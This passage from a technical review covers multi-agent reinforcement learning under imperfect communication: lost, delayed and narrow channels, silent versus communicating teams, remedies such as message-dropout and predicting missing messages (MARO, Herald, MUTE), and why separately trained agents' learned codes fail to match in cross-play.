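When a message is lost, TarMAC's softmax spreads its weight over the messages that arrive. If a receiver would have given three messages weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is lost, the other two get 0.67 and 0.33. The receiver's whole input then comes from messages it would have given little weight. In the earlier example with car 4, losing car 1's message changes the input from 0.87 to −0.11, because the message about the other road rises from 1% of the weight to 11%. Replacing the lost message with zeros helps little,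 because a signature of zeros has a dot product of 0 and so gets as much weight as an irrelevant message. TarMAC's receivers also include their own message in the sum, which can absorb some of the lost weight.

Attention makes the damage from lost messages more uneven. In a large CommNet team, losing any one message changes the average only a little. In TarMAC, losing a message that the receiver would have given little weight has almost no effect, but losing one important message can remove most of the receiver's useful input. A second round of communication adds another chance of failure. If each message independently has a 20% chance of being lost, a warning that one car relays for another arrives only 64% of the time.

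Complete sets of messages become rarer as the team grows. At 20% loss, a car in a team of 10 receives all nine messages on 13% of steps, and a car in a team of 20 receives all nineteen on 1.4%. A network trained only on complete sets therefore receives incomplete ones on most steps.

### How quickly performance falls

Zuo and colleagues tested the effect of message loss on ten tasks, with five training runs per method. They dropped between 10% and 100% of the messages in teams that had already finished training, then scored each method by the area under its curve of win rate against message loss rate. A team that won every episode at every loss rate in that range would score about 0.9.

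The study includes neither CommNet nor DIAL. The method most similar to CommNet in the study is IC3Net, which appears in the table below. MASIA combines all the agents' messages into a summary trained to capture the global state. MUTE, the study's own method, learns before the test to work without most messages.

| Task | IC3Net | TarMAC | MASIA | MUTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.048 | 0.000 | 0.131 | 0.554 |
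| Hallway Group | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.157 |
| StarCraft, 1o_10b_vs_1r | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| StarCraft, 1o_2r_vs_4r | 0.236 | 0.341 | 0.402 | 0.498 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.808 |
| StarCraft, Corridor | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.074 | 0.302 |
| StarCraft, Terran 10 v 10 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.209 | 0.364 |
| StarCraft, Zerg 10 v 10 | 0.011 | 0.087 | 0.139 | 0.319 |
| Junction, standard map, no vision | 0.558 | 0.386 | 0.446 | 0.609 |
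| Junction, hard map | 0.464 | 0.269 | 0.381 | 0.564 |

A low area can mean that a team failed when it lost messages, or that it never learned the task. In Hallway, four agents walk down corridors of different lengths, and each sees only its own position. The team wins only if all four reach the end at the same moment. Only MASIA and MUTE won every episode when all messages arrived, so TarMAC's area of 0.000 may not be a result of lost messages.

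MASIA's area of 0.018 on Hallway Group, a version of Hallway with seven agents in two groups, reflects a real collapse. The team won every episode on a perfect channel, but an area that small means it won at most about 36% when 10% of messages were lost.

Zuo and colleagues report that win rates on tasks including MMM2, Hallway and Corridor fall steeply once more than 20–30% of messages are lost. On MMM2, MASIA's win rate must have started falling before losses reached 20%. It won 94% of battles when all messages arrived, and keeping that rate from 10% to 20% loss would alone have given an area under the win-rate curve of 0.094, more than its score for the whole range.

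*Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* (2020) recorded message losses between two small computers on a Wi-Fi network and fitted three loss models to them, with average losses of 1.5%, 8.2% and 15.6%. Ordinary Wi-Fi therefore stays below the 20–30% mark, but MASIA would already fail on Hallway Group at the highest of these loss rates.

The junction scores are much higher. One reason may be that cars send a new message at every step, so a later message can often make up for a lost one. At 50% loss, the chance of losing three messages in a row from the same car is only one in eight. Cars can also do fairly well on the hard map without any messages. Losses cannot affect a team that sends nothing, so Singh and colleagues' silent team, which succeeded 47.0% of the time on that map, would score about 0.42 on this measure. That is higher than both TarMAC and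 MASIA, although the two studies used different implementations. The same calculation gives only 0.03 for the silent team on the standard map, where IC3Net's 0.558 suggests that its messages remained useful well into the range of loss rates.

IC3Net's averaging beat TarMAC's attention on both junction maps, but TarMAC did better on six of the other eight tasks. The areas depend so much on how well each method had learned the task that they don't show whether averaging or attention tolerates message loss better.

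### Losses without learning

Hand-written agents make it easier to separate the effect of the channel from the effect of training. In Bansal and Gangwani's navigation task, a coordinator sends each of four agents its next waypoint on a 20 × 20 grid. Each agent has 50 steps to visit three waypoints and knows their locations only from these messages.

| Channel | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 96.7% |
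| 40% of messages lost | 55.0% |
| 80% lost | 10.0% |
| 80% lost, in long bursts | 8.3% |
| Delay of 500 milliseconds | 65.8% |
| Clocks up to 10 steps apart | 52.2% |
| Information not refreshed for 20 steps | 2.5% |
| No messages | 3.6% |

Lost messages reduce performance so much because the size of the grid leaves agents few spare steps. Two random cells are about 13 moves apart on average, so visiting three waypoints takes about 40 of the 50 steps. At 80% loss, an order arrives on only ten steps, fewer than a single leg requires. The results are consistent with agents that move toward their waypoint when an order arrives and wander when none does.

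Delay does less damage because a waypoint stays correct until the agent reaches it. An agent acting on an old message goes to the wrong place only after the target has changed.

Bansal and Gangwani's perception task shows that a rule for combining messages can tolerate missing data but fail on wrong data. Four agents share maps of the objects they have detected, and each receiver keeps the highest value reported for every cell. The detection score stayed at 95.8 when messages were lost, but this is weak evidence of robustness because agents without messages also scored 95.8. When messages were out of date or contained false detections, the score fell to 14.0. Taking the maximum keeps a false detection even if every other agent reports an empty cell, whereas CommNet's averaging would have diluted it.

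### Messages that arrive late

Recurrent CommNet, DIAL and TarMAC all train with messages that are one step old, so a one-step delay causes no mismatch between training and use. Canesse and colleagues point out that TarMAC can avoid acting on old information by adding communication rounds within a step, but each added round uses as much bandwidth as the first.

Longer and less predictable delays are harder to handle. In *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave every message a random delay of one to five steps. They compared their own method with seven existing ones, which did not include CommNet or TarMAC, and trained each method separately at four levels of delay.

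On the StarCraft map 1o_2r_vs_4r, T2MAC, the evidence-based method described earlier, won 37.5% of games under the mildest delays and 20.3% under the most severe. Its results varied by more than 20 percentage points between training runs, so this drop is uncertain. G2ANet's win rate fell from 45.3% to 33.6% and TGCNet's from 63.3% to 49.2%. Gao and colleagues' own method, which sends predictions of what the sender will see next, fell from 87.5% to 63.3%. The teams had trained with the delays they faced in the test, so their win rates fell even after they had adapted.

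Random delay also produces gaps. If one message takes five steps to arrive and another, sent four steps later by the same sender, takes one step, both arrive together. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the receiver keeps only the newer one. On other steps, nothing arrives from that sender.

Whether a late message is worth using depends on two comparisons. Gao and colleagues score a message from agent $j$ to agent $i$ as

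$$c_{ij} = V^{g}_{ij} - \lambda V^{c}_{ij}.$$

The gain $V^g$ is the receiver's expected return with the late message minus its expected return with no message. The cost $V^c$ measures how far the late message moves the receiver's action probabilities from those it would have with an up-to-date one, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that cost. A three-step-old report of a parked car still has a high gain and almost no cost, but if the car is moving, the report may make the receiver brake for a cell the car has already left. Ignoring the cost ($\lambda = 0$) lowered the win rate in the paper's tests, and so did weighting it too heavily, which led agents to reject messages that would have helped.

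Liu and colleagues handle delay differently, by having each agent learn how long to wait for messages before it acts. Waiting lets more messages arrive but delays the action. At the junction, where a car must choose gas or brake at every step, there may be no time to wait.

### Channels that are too narrow

A narrow channel delivers every message but limits its size. Canesse and colleagues define an agent's budget as

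$$\sigma \times k \times d \le \beta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the share of the team it sends to, $k$ the number of rounds per step and $d$ the count of numbers in a message. A budget of 64 allows one round of 64 numbers to everyone, or two rounds of 32. The researchers reduced the budget from 64 to 1 by repeated halving, and trained every method from scratch at each size with four random seeds. Their results therefore show how well a team can learn with a small channel, and not what happens when a trained team suddenly loses bandwidth.

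CommNet and IC3Net either did poorly throughout or deteriorated quickly as the budget shrank. TarMAC did much the same, except in a navigation task, where it was more stable. Canesse and colleagues' own method, which separates the message from the vector used to choose an action, lost only a little performance.

Much of CommNet's decline occurs because it uses the same vector for its message and its policy. TarMAC already has a separate message, and on the hard junction map it worked almost as well when the message's value was a single number. But a tight limit on communication may leave too little room for the signatures that direct attention.

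Pina and colleagues tested compression that removes detail from a message before sending it and reconstructs an approximation at the other end. Their agents could still learn with messages cut to a fraction of their usual ten numbers, but performed worse as compression increased. This is less severe than losing a message, since the receiver still gets some version of each one.

### Silenced teams and silent teams

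A comparison "without messages" can use either of two teams. Removing messages from a team that learned with them shows how far that team relies on them, while training another team without any shows how much the task needs them.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) tested both kinds on four small two-dimensional games, using the actor-critic method MADDPG. In the most severe setting, messages rarely got through unless the agents were very close to each other. The table gives average rewards with standard deviations. Higher rewards are better.

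| Game | Trained with messages, perfect channel | Trained with messages, heavy loss | Trained in silence, heavy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple_Tag | 75.9 ± 65.3 | 1.5 ± 5.2 | 71.2 ± 70.9 |
| Simple_Spread | −138.7 ± 26.0 | −191.9 ± 26.8 | −169.6 ± 27.1 |
| Simple_Reference | 51.0 ± 62.6 | 4.0 ± 12.9 | 41.0 ± 4.1 |
| Simple_Adversary | −6.7 ± 5.1 | −45.3 ± 21.8 | −7.8 ± 5.5 |

In Simple_Tag, a pursuit game, the team trained with messages scored only 4.7 points more than the team trained without them while the channel worked, a gap far smaller than the variation in either score. When the channel failed, the score of the team trained with messages fell by 74.4 points, because it had learned to rely on messages that the game hardly required. In the other games, teams trained with messages also scored lower than teams trained without them under heavy message loss. Simple_Spread was the only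 game in which messages clearly helped while the channel worked.

The silent team should do equally well on any channel because it uses no messages, yet its score in Simple_Tag was only 5.2 on a perfect channel and rose as losses increased. The researchers most likely tested it with messages switched on, so a network that had never received a message in training had to act on them. Heavier losses would then have raised its score by removing most of those messages. The paper's text describes this team as the worst in every condition, but its own figures for heavy loss contradict that.

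Which messages go missing also matters. When losses came in random bursts, the team trained with messages still scored 54.4 in Simple_Tag at the most severe level, but it scored only 19.5 at the mildest level of distance-based loss. The paper does not give average loss rates for the two settings, so the distance-based channel may have lost more messages. Each loss could also do more harm when it depends on distance, because messages from far away describe what the receiver cannot see for itself.

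On StarCraft's Corridor map, six units fight 24 weaker ones in a narrow passage. Zuo and colleagues report that MAPPO, a policy-gradient method without messages, won 77% of battles after 4 million training steps, compared with 73% for MUTE. A silent team with a 77% win rate would have an area of about 0.69 on their message-loss measure, more than twice MUTE's 0.302 and far above the areas for the other communicating methods.

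MUTE's training switched from improving play to reducing messages after 2 million steps, when MAPPO was winning only 42% of its games. So messages may have helped the agents learn Corridor faster, even though a silent team could eventually play it just as well. Pina and colleagues saw something similar on a simpler StarCraft map, 3s_vs_5z, where adding their messages to QMIX made it learn sooner but adding them to VDN, another silent method, helped little.

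Messages can also slow learning. *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that adding communication without regard to the environment burdens learning and may bring no benefit. This fits the StarCraft comparison described earlier, in which QMIX outperformed TarMAC.

A team can use messages as a temporary aid during training. In *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) gradually withdrew messages while each agent learned to reconstruct their content from its own history. The final team sent no messages and performed as well as, or nearly as well as, methods that kept communication. This approach can work only where an agent's own history contains clues to what its teammates would have told it.

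### What makes a task need messages

The clearest case is a task in which one agent has information that the others cannot obtain. In Bansal and Gangwani's navigation task, an agent cannot learn where its waypoints are without communication, however long it trains. On 1o_2r_vs_4r, as Pina and colleagues describe it, every unit starts in a random place and only the overseer, which cannot attack, knows where the enemy is. On Corridor, by contrast, six units fight side by side in a passage, so the others can probably see most of what any one of them could report.

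Small changes in what agents observe can therefore change how much they need messages. On the standard junction map, cars that could not communicate usually avoided collisions when they could see the cells around them, but almost never did without that view, even though the roads and rules were the same. Seeing nearby cells had given them most of the information they would otherwise have needed from messages.

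Shared conventions can replace messages too. If Hallway's agents always started at the same distances from the end, each could learn to wait a fixed number of steps so that all four arrived together without communicating. When the starting positions vary, an agent that sees only its own position cannot know how long to wait.

*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a small game in which agents that sent no messages failed to learn to cooperate at all. Replacing a trained team's messages with random ones sharply lowered its reward, which is consistent with the agents having acted on the messages' content.

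The cost of acting alone matters as well. In Pina and colleagues' hunting game, four agents chase two moving prey on a 7 × 7 grid. A catch needs at least two agents and earns the team 20 points, and an agent that attacks alone costs the team 2, 3 or 4 points, depending on the setting. Silent agents learned to hunt at the mildest penalty but not at the other two. An agent deciding whether to attack breaks even, counting only the immediate reward, if the chance $q$ that a partner joins in satisfies

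$$20q - L(1-q) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{L}{20+L},$$

where $L$ is the penalty. This gives 9%, 13% and 17% for the three settings. These are low hurdles for a trained pair, but early in training, when agents still move almost at random, a partner may join in less often than that. The agents then learn to avoid attacking before they have learned to attack together.

Messages could let an agent attack only when a partner is ready. At the two harsher penalties, CommNet succeeded, as did Pina and colleagues' own method, but MASIA and TarMAC failed, so having a channel was not enough. The failure of the agents without messages does not prove that the game is impossible without them, because those agents used VDN and QMIX, which score each agent's actions separately before combining the scores. This makes it hard to learn an action that is rewarded only if a partner does the same.

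Agents can recover from a missed message more easily at the junction than in Hallway. A car that misses a message can brake and wait for the next one, losing a few hundredths of a point per step. In Hallway, if one agent reaches the end a step too early, the episode ends and the team gets no reward.

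## Training agents for a channel that fails

Teams trained on a perfect channel do badly when messages go missing, partly because they never had to act without them. The most direct remedy is to drop messages during training.

### Dropping messages on purpose

In *Message-Dropout*, Kim, Cho and Sung (2019) had each agent send its whole observation to the others. During training, the algorithm set all of an incoming message's values to zero with probability $p$, independently for each message, and left the agent's own observation unchanged. An agent with two teammates therefore learned to act with both messages, with either one alone, and with none.

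Dropping messages during training was originally meant mainly to speed up learning, because an agent with many teammates receives a large input. In the pursuit game used to test it, six or eight agents hunt two evaders on a grid and have to surround each one to catch it. Dropout rates of 0.2 to 0.3 gave the most catches. In teams of eight, agents that trained with every message caught fewer evaders than agents that never communicated.

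Kim and colleagues then broke links between trained agents. With half the links broken, agents trained with dropout caught more evaders than those trained with every message or with none. With all links broken, agents trained without messages did best, but those trained with dropout still did better than those trained with every message.

After training, the network multiplies the weights on incoming messages by $1-p$, so that a full set of messages has the same average effect as the thinned sets in training. On a channel that loses messages, this scaling makes their average effect too weak. At $p = 0.2$, the average is 0.8 of full strength when every message arrives, but 0.4 when half go missing. If the channel is expected to lose messages at about the training rate, it is better to leave the scaling out.

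Agents can also train on a channel that loses messages. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2020) used a game in which a speaker sees which of five landmarks is the target and a listener has to go there. In one version, the channel lost 25% of messages, and the listener received zeros instead. The agents trained on stored episodes, whose messages soon go out of date. The paper's correction replaces each stored message with the one the speaker would send now, then passes it through a simulated channel that also loses 25%. Leaving the losses out of this simulation removed almost all the benefit of the correction.

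The researchers then tested trained agents at several loss rates. Agents trained with 25% loss held up much better than those trained with none. Ahilan and Dayan suggest that the listener, which can observe its own velocity, had learned to keep moving in the same direction when no message came. That works in this game because the target doesn't move, but it would be a poor rule at a junction where another car may have started to move.

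*Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* argues that training with a fixed random loss pattern cannot prepare agents for real wireless losses, which come in bursts and vary over time and between places.

### Predicting a missing message

Dropout trains an agent to act without a message. An agent can also estimate what the missing message would have contained. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for this called MARO. "Hybrid execution" means that agents may have anything from a perfect channel to no channel, and do not know in advance which. At each step, agent $i$ receives agent $j$'s observation with a probability given by a matrix that the agents never see.

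MARO's agents share their observations directly and do not learn a code. Their policies train with everyone's observations available. Alongside them, an LSTM learns to predict how much each agent's observation will change by the next step. After training, every agent runs its own copy of this predictor and fills the gaps in what it receives:

$$\tilde o^{\,j}_{t+1} = \begin{cases} o^{\,j}_{t+1} & \text{if } j\text{'s message arrives} \\ \tilde o^{\,j}_{t} + \hat\Delta^{\,j}_{t} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

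Here $\tilde o^{\,j}$ is the receiver's current picture of agent $j$'s observation, and $\hat\Delta^{\,j}$ is the predicted change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that robot B was last heard from at position 4.0, moving 0.5 per step, and the predictor expects it to keep that speed. But B slows to 0.4 per step, and its next three messages do not arrive.

| Step | Message | B's position | Estimate | Error |
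|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost | 4.4 | 4.0 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Lost | 4.8 | 4.5 + 0.5 = 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Lost | 5.2 | 5.0 + 0.5 = 5.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | Arrives | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 |

The errors build up because each prediction starts from the previous one. If every step adds a new error $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by $a$, the error after $k$ consecutive losses is

$$e_k = \varepsilon\,(1 + a + a^2 + \cdots + a^{k-1}).$$

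In the example, $a = 1$ and the error grows steadily. With $a = 1.2$, ten losses in a row give an error of $26\varepsilon$. With $a = 0.8$, the error never exceeds $5\varepsilon$. A value like 0.8 could arise if B is heading for a fixed goal and will reach it whatever path it takes.

If messages are lost independently with probability $p$, a run of consecutive losses lasts $1/(1-p)$ steps on average, which is 2 steps at 50% loss and 10 at 90%. At 90% loss, about 12% of these runs last longer than 20 steps.

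Santos and colleagues tested MARO on six tasks with four learning algorithms, drawing a new loss rate between 0 and 100% for each episode. MARO did at least as well as every alternative in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and algorithm. The alternatives included message-dropout with varying rates and a version of message-dropout that also told the agent which messages were missing.

The gap was widest in a task where four agents must cover landmarks but each sees positions along only one axis. With MAPPO as the learning algorithm, agents limited to their own observations averaged −1,117, those using message-dropout −1,112 and those using MARO −827. MARO kept its lead when links failed at different rates in each direction and when those rates changed every five steps.

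In a foraging game with QMIX, MARO scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for message-dropout. MARO's results fell when few messages arrived, probably because its policies had never had to rely almost entirely on predictions during training. Adding dropout to MARO, with predictions replacing the missing observations, raised its score to 0.60. Dropout did not help on every task, so the researchers treat it as a setting to tune.

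The tests also made the predictor's task easier, because every observation arrived at the first step of each episode, and a single exchange is enough to learn the position of a stationary target.

### Predicting the steps that matter

MARO's predictor treats all its training data alike, including random exploratory moves and behaviour the policy has since abandoned. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, give more weight to steps that turned out well. They use the advantage $\hat A_t$, which measures how much better an action did than the critic expected, and multiply the prediction error at each step by a weight

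$$w_t \propto \max(0,\; 1 + \lambda \hat A_t),$$

scaled so that the weights average 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the value used in the study, three steps with advantages of 0.5, 0 and −2 get weights of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.

The table gives average returns for the three tasks in which the original MARO lost performance. In HearSee, one agent sees the landmark but not its own position, while the other sees both agents but not the landmark. In the other two tasks, each agent sees only one axis.

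| Task | Predictor | All messages lost | 80% lost | None lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | MARO | −102.6 ± 26.9 | −35.9 ± 4.4 | −24.4 ± 0.7 |
| HearSee | Value-aware | −37.5 ± 2.9 | −26.3 ± 1.2 | −24.3 ± 1.2 |
| One axis, two agents | MARO | −213.8 ± 20.6 | −171.4 ± 6.5 | −153.8 ± 0.7 |
| One axis, two agents | Value-aware | −188.9 ± 2.6 | −163.5 ± 1.6 | −153.8 ± 0.7 |
| One axis, four agents | MARO | −1,264.4 ± 19.9 | −981.7 ± 17.6 | −834.4 ± 11.4 |
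| One axis, four agents | Value-aware | −1,133.6 ± 9.3 | −937.0 ± 15.8 | −834.4 ± 11.4 |

The weighting helps mainly when fewer than 40% of messages arrive, because the agents then act mostly on predictions. It brought no gain on two further tasks. In one of them, a listener has to find a target that only a speaker can see, yet the original MARO scored nearly the same with every message lost (−27.0) as with none lost (−27.2). The listener must have found out the target, so these tests probably also let the first exchange through.

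Some of the improvement may come from differences in training. The value-aware predictor trained on the same batches as the policy, while the original used its own settings and a buffer of stored steps, so the new predictor may have seen more recent behaviour. In the four-agent task, agents using the new predictor earned −1,134 when every message was lost. This is no better than the −1,117 that Santos and colleagues' agents earned with only their own observations, although the two studies used different training settings. The tests involved at most four agents and no bursts of lost messages.

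### Adding prediction to a trained team

In November 2026, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) published *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*. Their module, Herald, adds prediction to a team that has already trained on a perfect channel, without changing the team's weights. It predicts learned messages, which in this team consist of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, plus the sender's last action. When a message from agent $j$ is missing, the receiver's copy of Herald goes through these steps:

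1. It raises a counter of how many steps have passed since $j$'s last message, and fills the gap with a learned placeholder, so that a missing message does not look like a message of zeros.
2. It updates a memory of the whole team's situation.
3. From this memory and the messages that did arrive, it predicts a probability for each possible value in the missing message.
4. It estimates its confidence $c$ in the prediction, between 0 and 1.
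5. It passes the prediction to the team's network and adds $\log c$ to that message's attention score.

The last step multiplies the message's share of attention by $c$ before softmax rescales the weights. In the earlier case, three messages had weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and losing the first left the other two with 0.67 and 0.33. If Herald replaces the lost message with a good prediction at a confidence of 0.5, the weights become 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15. The receiver still gives the first teammate the most weight, but less than it would give that teammate's real message.

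Herald trains in two stages. It first learns from 240 episodes played on a perfect channel, with messages deleted afterwards so that the correct predictions are known. But Herald's predictions change how agents act, which leads the team into situations those episodes don't cover, so the second stage collects another 240 episodes with Herald running on a lossy channel. On StarCraft's Corridor map, leaving out the second stage lowered performance by 5.0 percentage points.

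The table gives win rates in percent over 1,000 battles with 90% of messages lost. MATCH is another method that predicts missing messages.

| Map | Perfect channel | Herald | MATCH | MARO | Last message reused | Missing messages left out | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 81.8 | 79.2 | 75.8 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 51.6 |
| 2s3z | 80.8 | 79.3 | 73.6 | 51.2 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 50.6 |
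| 3s_vs_3z | 93.0 | 91.6 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 70.9 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 39.3 | 30.1 | 15.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| Corridor | 57.9 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 41.6 | 16.5 | 13.5 | 6.1 |

Herald kept 92.1% of the perfect-channel win rate, averaged over the five maps. A poor prediction can be worse than none, as MARO's results on 2s3z and 5m_vs_6m show. Hu and colleagues also tried filling gaps with the prediction model the agents learned in their original training. On four of the five maps, this did worse than discarding every message.

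The comparison puts MARO and MATCH at a disadvantage, because both normally train the policy as well as the predictor, and here the policy stayed fixed. Herald is also limited by the team it repairs. Its 52.5% on Corridor is well below the 77% that Zuo and colleagues measured for MAPPO without messages, though MAPPO had trained for eight times as many steps.

Prediction also depends on having familiar teammates. Herald has a fixed input position and a learned code for each sender, and both Herald and MARO learn how particular teammates behave. A replacement teammate that behaved differently would make their predictions less accurate, even if it sent messages in the same code.

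### Removing messages the team can do without

A team that needs fewer messages has less to lose on a bad channel. MUTE, from Zuo and colleagues, starts with a team that has learned to play with unlimited communication, then works out which messages it can drop. It defines the value of agent $i$'s message as

$$\Delta Q_i = Q(\tau, \mathbf a) - Q(\tau, \tilde{\mathbf a}_i),$$

where $Q$ is the team's predicted return, $\tau$ the agents' histories and $\mathbf a$ their actions. In $\tilde{\mathbf a}_i$, the sender's action stays the same, but its teammates choose theirs without the message. If a warning makes another car brake and raises the predicted return from −3 to 5, its value is 8. If the other car would have braked anyway, the value is 0, however much information the message contains.

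Working this out separately for every message would take too long, so a network with attention learns to estimate all the values at once. MUTE then trains the team to reduce

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal M_{\text{low}}} \lVert m \rVert_1 + \beta \sum_i \left(Q_i^{*} - Q_i\right)^2.$$

The first term sums the absolute values of the entries in all low-value messages ($\mathcal M_{\text{low}}$), which pushes these messages towards zero. The second, an anchoring term, keeps each agent's Q-values close to those of the original team, $Q_i^{*}$. The weight $\beta$ balances the two.

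The pruning has to be gradual because messages can duplicate each other. When two cars report the same obstacle, each message has a value near zero while the other is present, but removing both at once would lose the warning. With gradual pruning, as one message is weakened, the other becomes more valuable and is no longer pushed toward removal. Zuo and colleagues argue that training ends up keeping one of the two.

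MUTE cut communication by 99% in Hallway and 90% in Hallway Group while winning every episode. It kept about 5% of messages at the traffic junction and about 20% on the StarCraft map 1o_2r_vs_4r. On Zerg 10 v 10, MUTE won 55% of battles with 2% of its messages, while MASIA won 49% using all of its messages. The main exception was Terran 10 v 10, where other methods overtook MUTE while it was pruning.

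Both parts of the method were necessary. Without the anchoring term, the win rate on MMM2 fell from about 95% to below 30%. On 1o_10b_vs_1r, the win rate was about 80% when MUTE chose which messages to prune by value, and about 50% when the same number were pruned at random.

MUTE never trains with lost messages. It probably tolerates them, as the earlier dropout tests showed, because its agents regularly receive values near zero. But the few messages that remain are the ones whose loss would hurt the team most. MUTE also estimates the value of each message separately, so it may miss messages that matter only in combination.

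### Making old information last

A receiver can also keep using old information, most simply by storing each teammate's last message. In temporal message control, introduced in 2020, a sender transmits only when its new message differs enough from the last one it sent, or when a time limit runs out. Receivers reuse the stored message until it expires.

Training makes this safer by penalizing rapid changes in an agent's messages. It also rewards a clear margin between the best and second-best actions, so that a slightly outdated message is less likely to change the choice. The method cut communication by up to 80%. However, the sender records a message as sent even if it never arrives. If the situation stays the same, the sender does not repeat the message until the time limit, so one lost message can leave the receiver with outdated information for many steps.

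In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (Koirala and Campbell, September 2026), each robot stores a plan of action instead. The robots cross a shared space, and each sees only its own goal and the nearest other robot. At every step, a robot uses the messages it receives to generate a short sequence of actions, and carries out the first. At the next step, it adds some noise to the previous plan and refines the result. If no messages arrive, it can continue with the old plan, adjusted to what it sees.

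The old plan's influence fades with time because each new plan gives the previous one a weight of $1 - 1/S$, where $S$ is the number of refinement steps used to make the first plan. With $S = 10$, a plan's direct share falls to 35% after ten new plans.

With messages, 97% of robots in groups of four reached their goals without a collision, compared with 31% for a version without communication. The researchers then switched off all messages for part of each episode. In the example they show, all four robots still reached their goals with messages off 75% of the time, but only one did at 95%. Over 50 episodes at each level, success fell gradually as messages were off for more of the episode.

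Koirala and Campbell credit the stored plans, since the robots never trained with dropped messages. But in one part of the training, the same network chose actions from a robot's own observation alone, which is much like practising with every message missing. They did not test the robots without stored plans, so it is unclear how much the plans helped. The robots learned by imitating an expert that could see everyone, and agents that learn by trial and error may not produce such dependable plans.

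### What each remedy assumes about losses

| Remedy | Losses in training | Losses in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Message-dropout | Independent, at a fixed rate | Half or all links broken |
| Training with corrected replay | Independent, 25% | Independent, several rates |
| MARO | None, or independent at random rates | Unknown rate from 0 to 100%, sometimes changing during the episode |
| Value-aware MARO | None | Independent, six rates from 0 to 100% |
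| Herald | Independent, 80%, 90% or 95% | 60% to 97.5%, independent or in mild bursts |
| MUTE | None | Rates from 10% to 100% |
| Stored action plans | None | All messages off for a set share of steps |

The exact loss rate in training seems to matter little. Copies of Herald trained at 80%, 90% and 95% loss did about equally well across the test range, and Ahilan and Dayan's agents coped with rates they had not trained on. A designer can therefore prepare a team for losses without knowing the rate in advance.

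Bursts of lost messages are a harder problem, but these studies test them much less. In Herald's test, gaps were 1.43 times as long as with independent losses, or about 14 steps instead of 10 at a 90% loss rate. A robot that drives behind a building may receive nothing for far longer. Two channels can both lose half their messages, one in gaps of about 2 steps and the other in blackouts of 20. In the example with robot B, the position error would reach 0.2 on the first channel and 2.0 on the second. Stored messages and plans go out of date in the same way. Agents trained with dropout have no estimate that can drift, but during a blackout they can act only on their own observations.

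None of these remedies protects a team against false messages. Ordinary interference mostly causes losses, because receivers discard data packets that fail an error check, but a message altered by an attacker can pass that check. Herald's predictor would then give the message full weight and store it in its memory of the team. Hu and colleagues therefore add a separate verifier, which checks whether each message is consistent with the sender's history and the other messages, and treats suspicious ones as missing. They had to train a different verifier for each of three kinds of attack. The verifier can also reject useful information. When attackers changed only 10 of a message's 33 entries, the team sometimes won more often without the verifier, because the other 23 entries were still correct.

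## Messages between agents trained separately

Message-dropout and prediction help when messages go missing, but teammates from different training runs may misread each other's messages even when they arrive on time and intact.

### Why a learned code is arbitrary

Suppose one car has to tell another whether a crossing is clear or blocked, and can send only a 0 or a 1. It can use 1 for "clear" and 0 for "blocked", or the reverse. Either code works perfectly if the receiver uses it too, so the reward doesn't favor either one, and chance factors such as the random starting weights determine which code the pair learns. If each code is equally likely, a sender from one training run and a receiver from another will use the same code half the time. Otherwise, the receiver gets every message wrong, which is worse than guessing.

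With $n$ situations and $n$ signals, there are $n!$ equally good codes. For three situations, that makes six. Compared with the sender's code, one of the six agrees on all three signals, three agree on one signal, and two agree on none. On average, the receiver understands

$$\frac{3+1+1+1+0+0}{6} = 1$$

signal out of three. In general, each signal has a $1/n$ chance of meaning the same thing to both agents, so the expected score is $1/n$. A receiver that ignored the messages and guessed would score the same.

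| Situations and signals | Possible codes | Codes agree fully | Codes agree on nothing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 17% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% | 38% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.83% | 37% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.00003% | 37% | 0.10 |

In DIAL's digit game, agents have 16 four-bit patterns for ten digits, which allows $16!/6!$ codes, or about 29 billion. The reward for a correct digit is the same under every code, though training may reach some codes more often than others, which would improve the odds that separately trained agents learn the same one. The 500 agents in the lever game avoided this problem because they all learned in one training run.

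### Cross-play and zero-shot coordination

To measure cross-play in a two-player game, researchers usually train several pairs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. They then swap partners between pairs. Suppose agent $A$ trained with $B$, and $A'$ trained with $B'$, where $A$ and $A'$ play the first role. If $J$ is the average return of a pairing, the cross-play score is

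$$\frac{J(A, B') + J(A', B)}{2}.$$

A large gap between self-play and cross-play means that the agents rely on conventions from their own training run.

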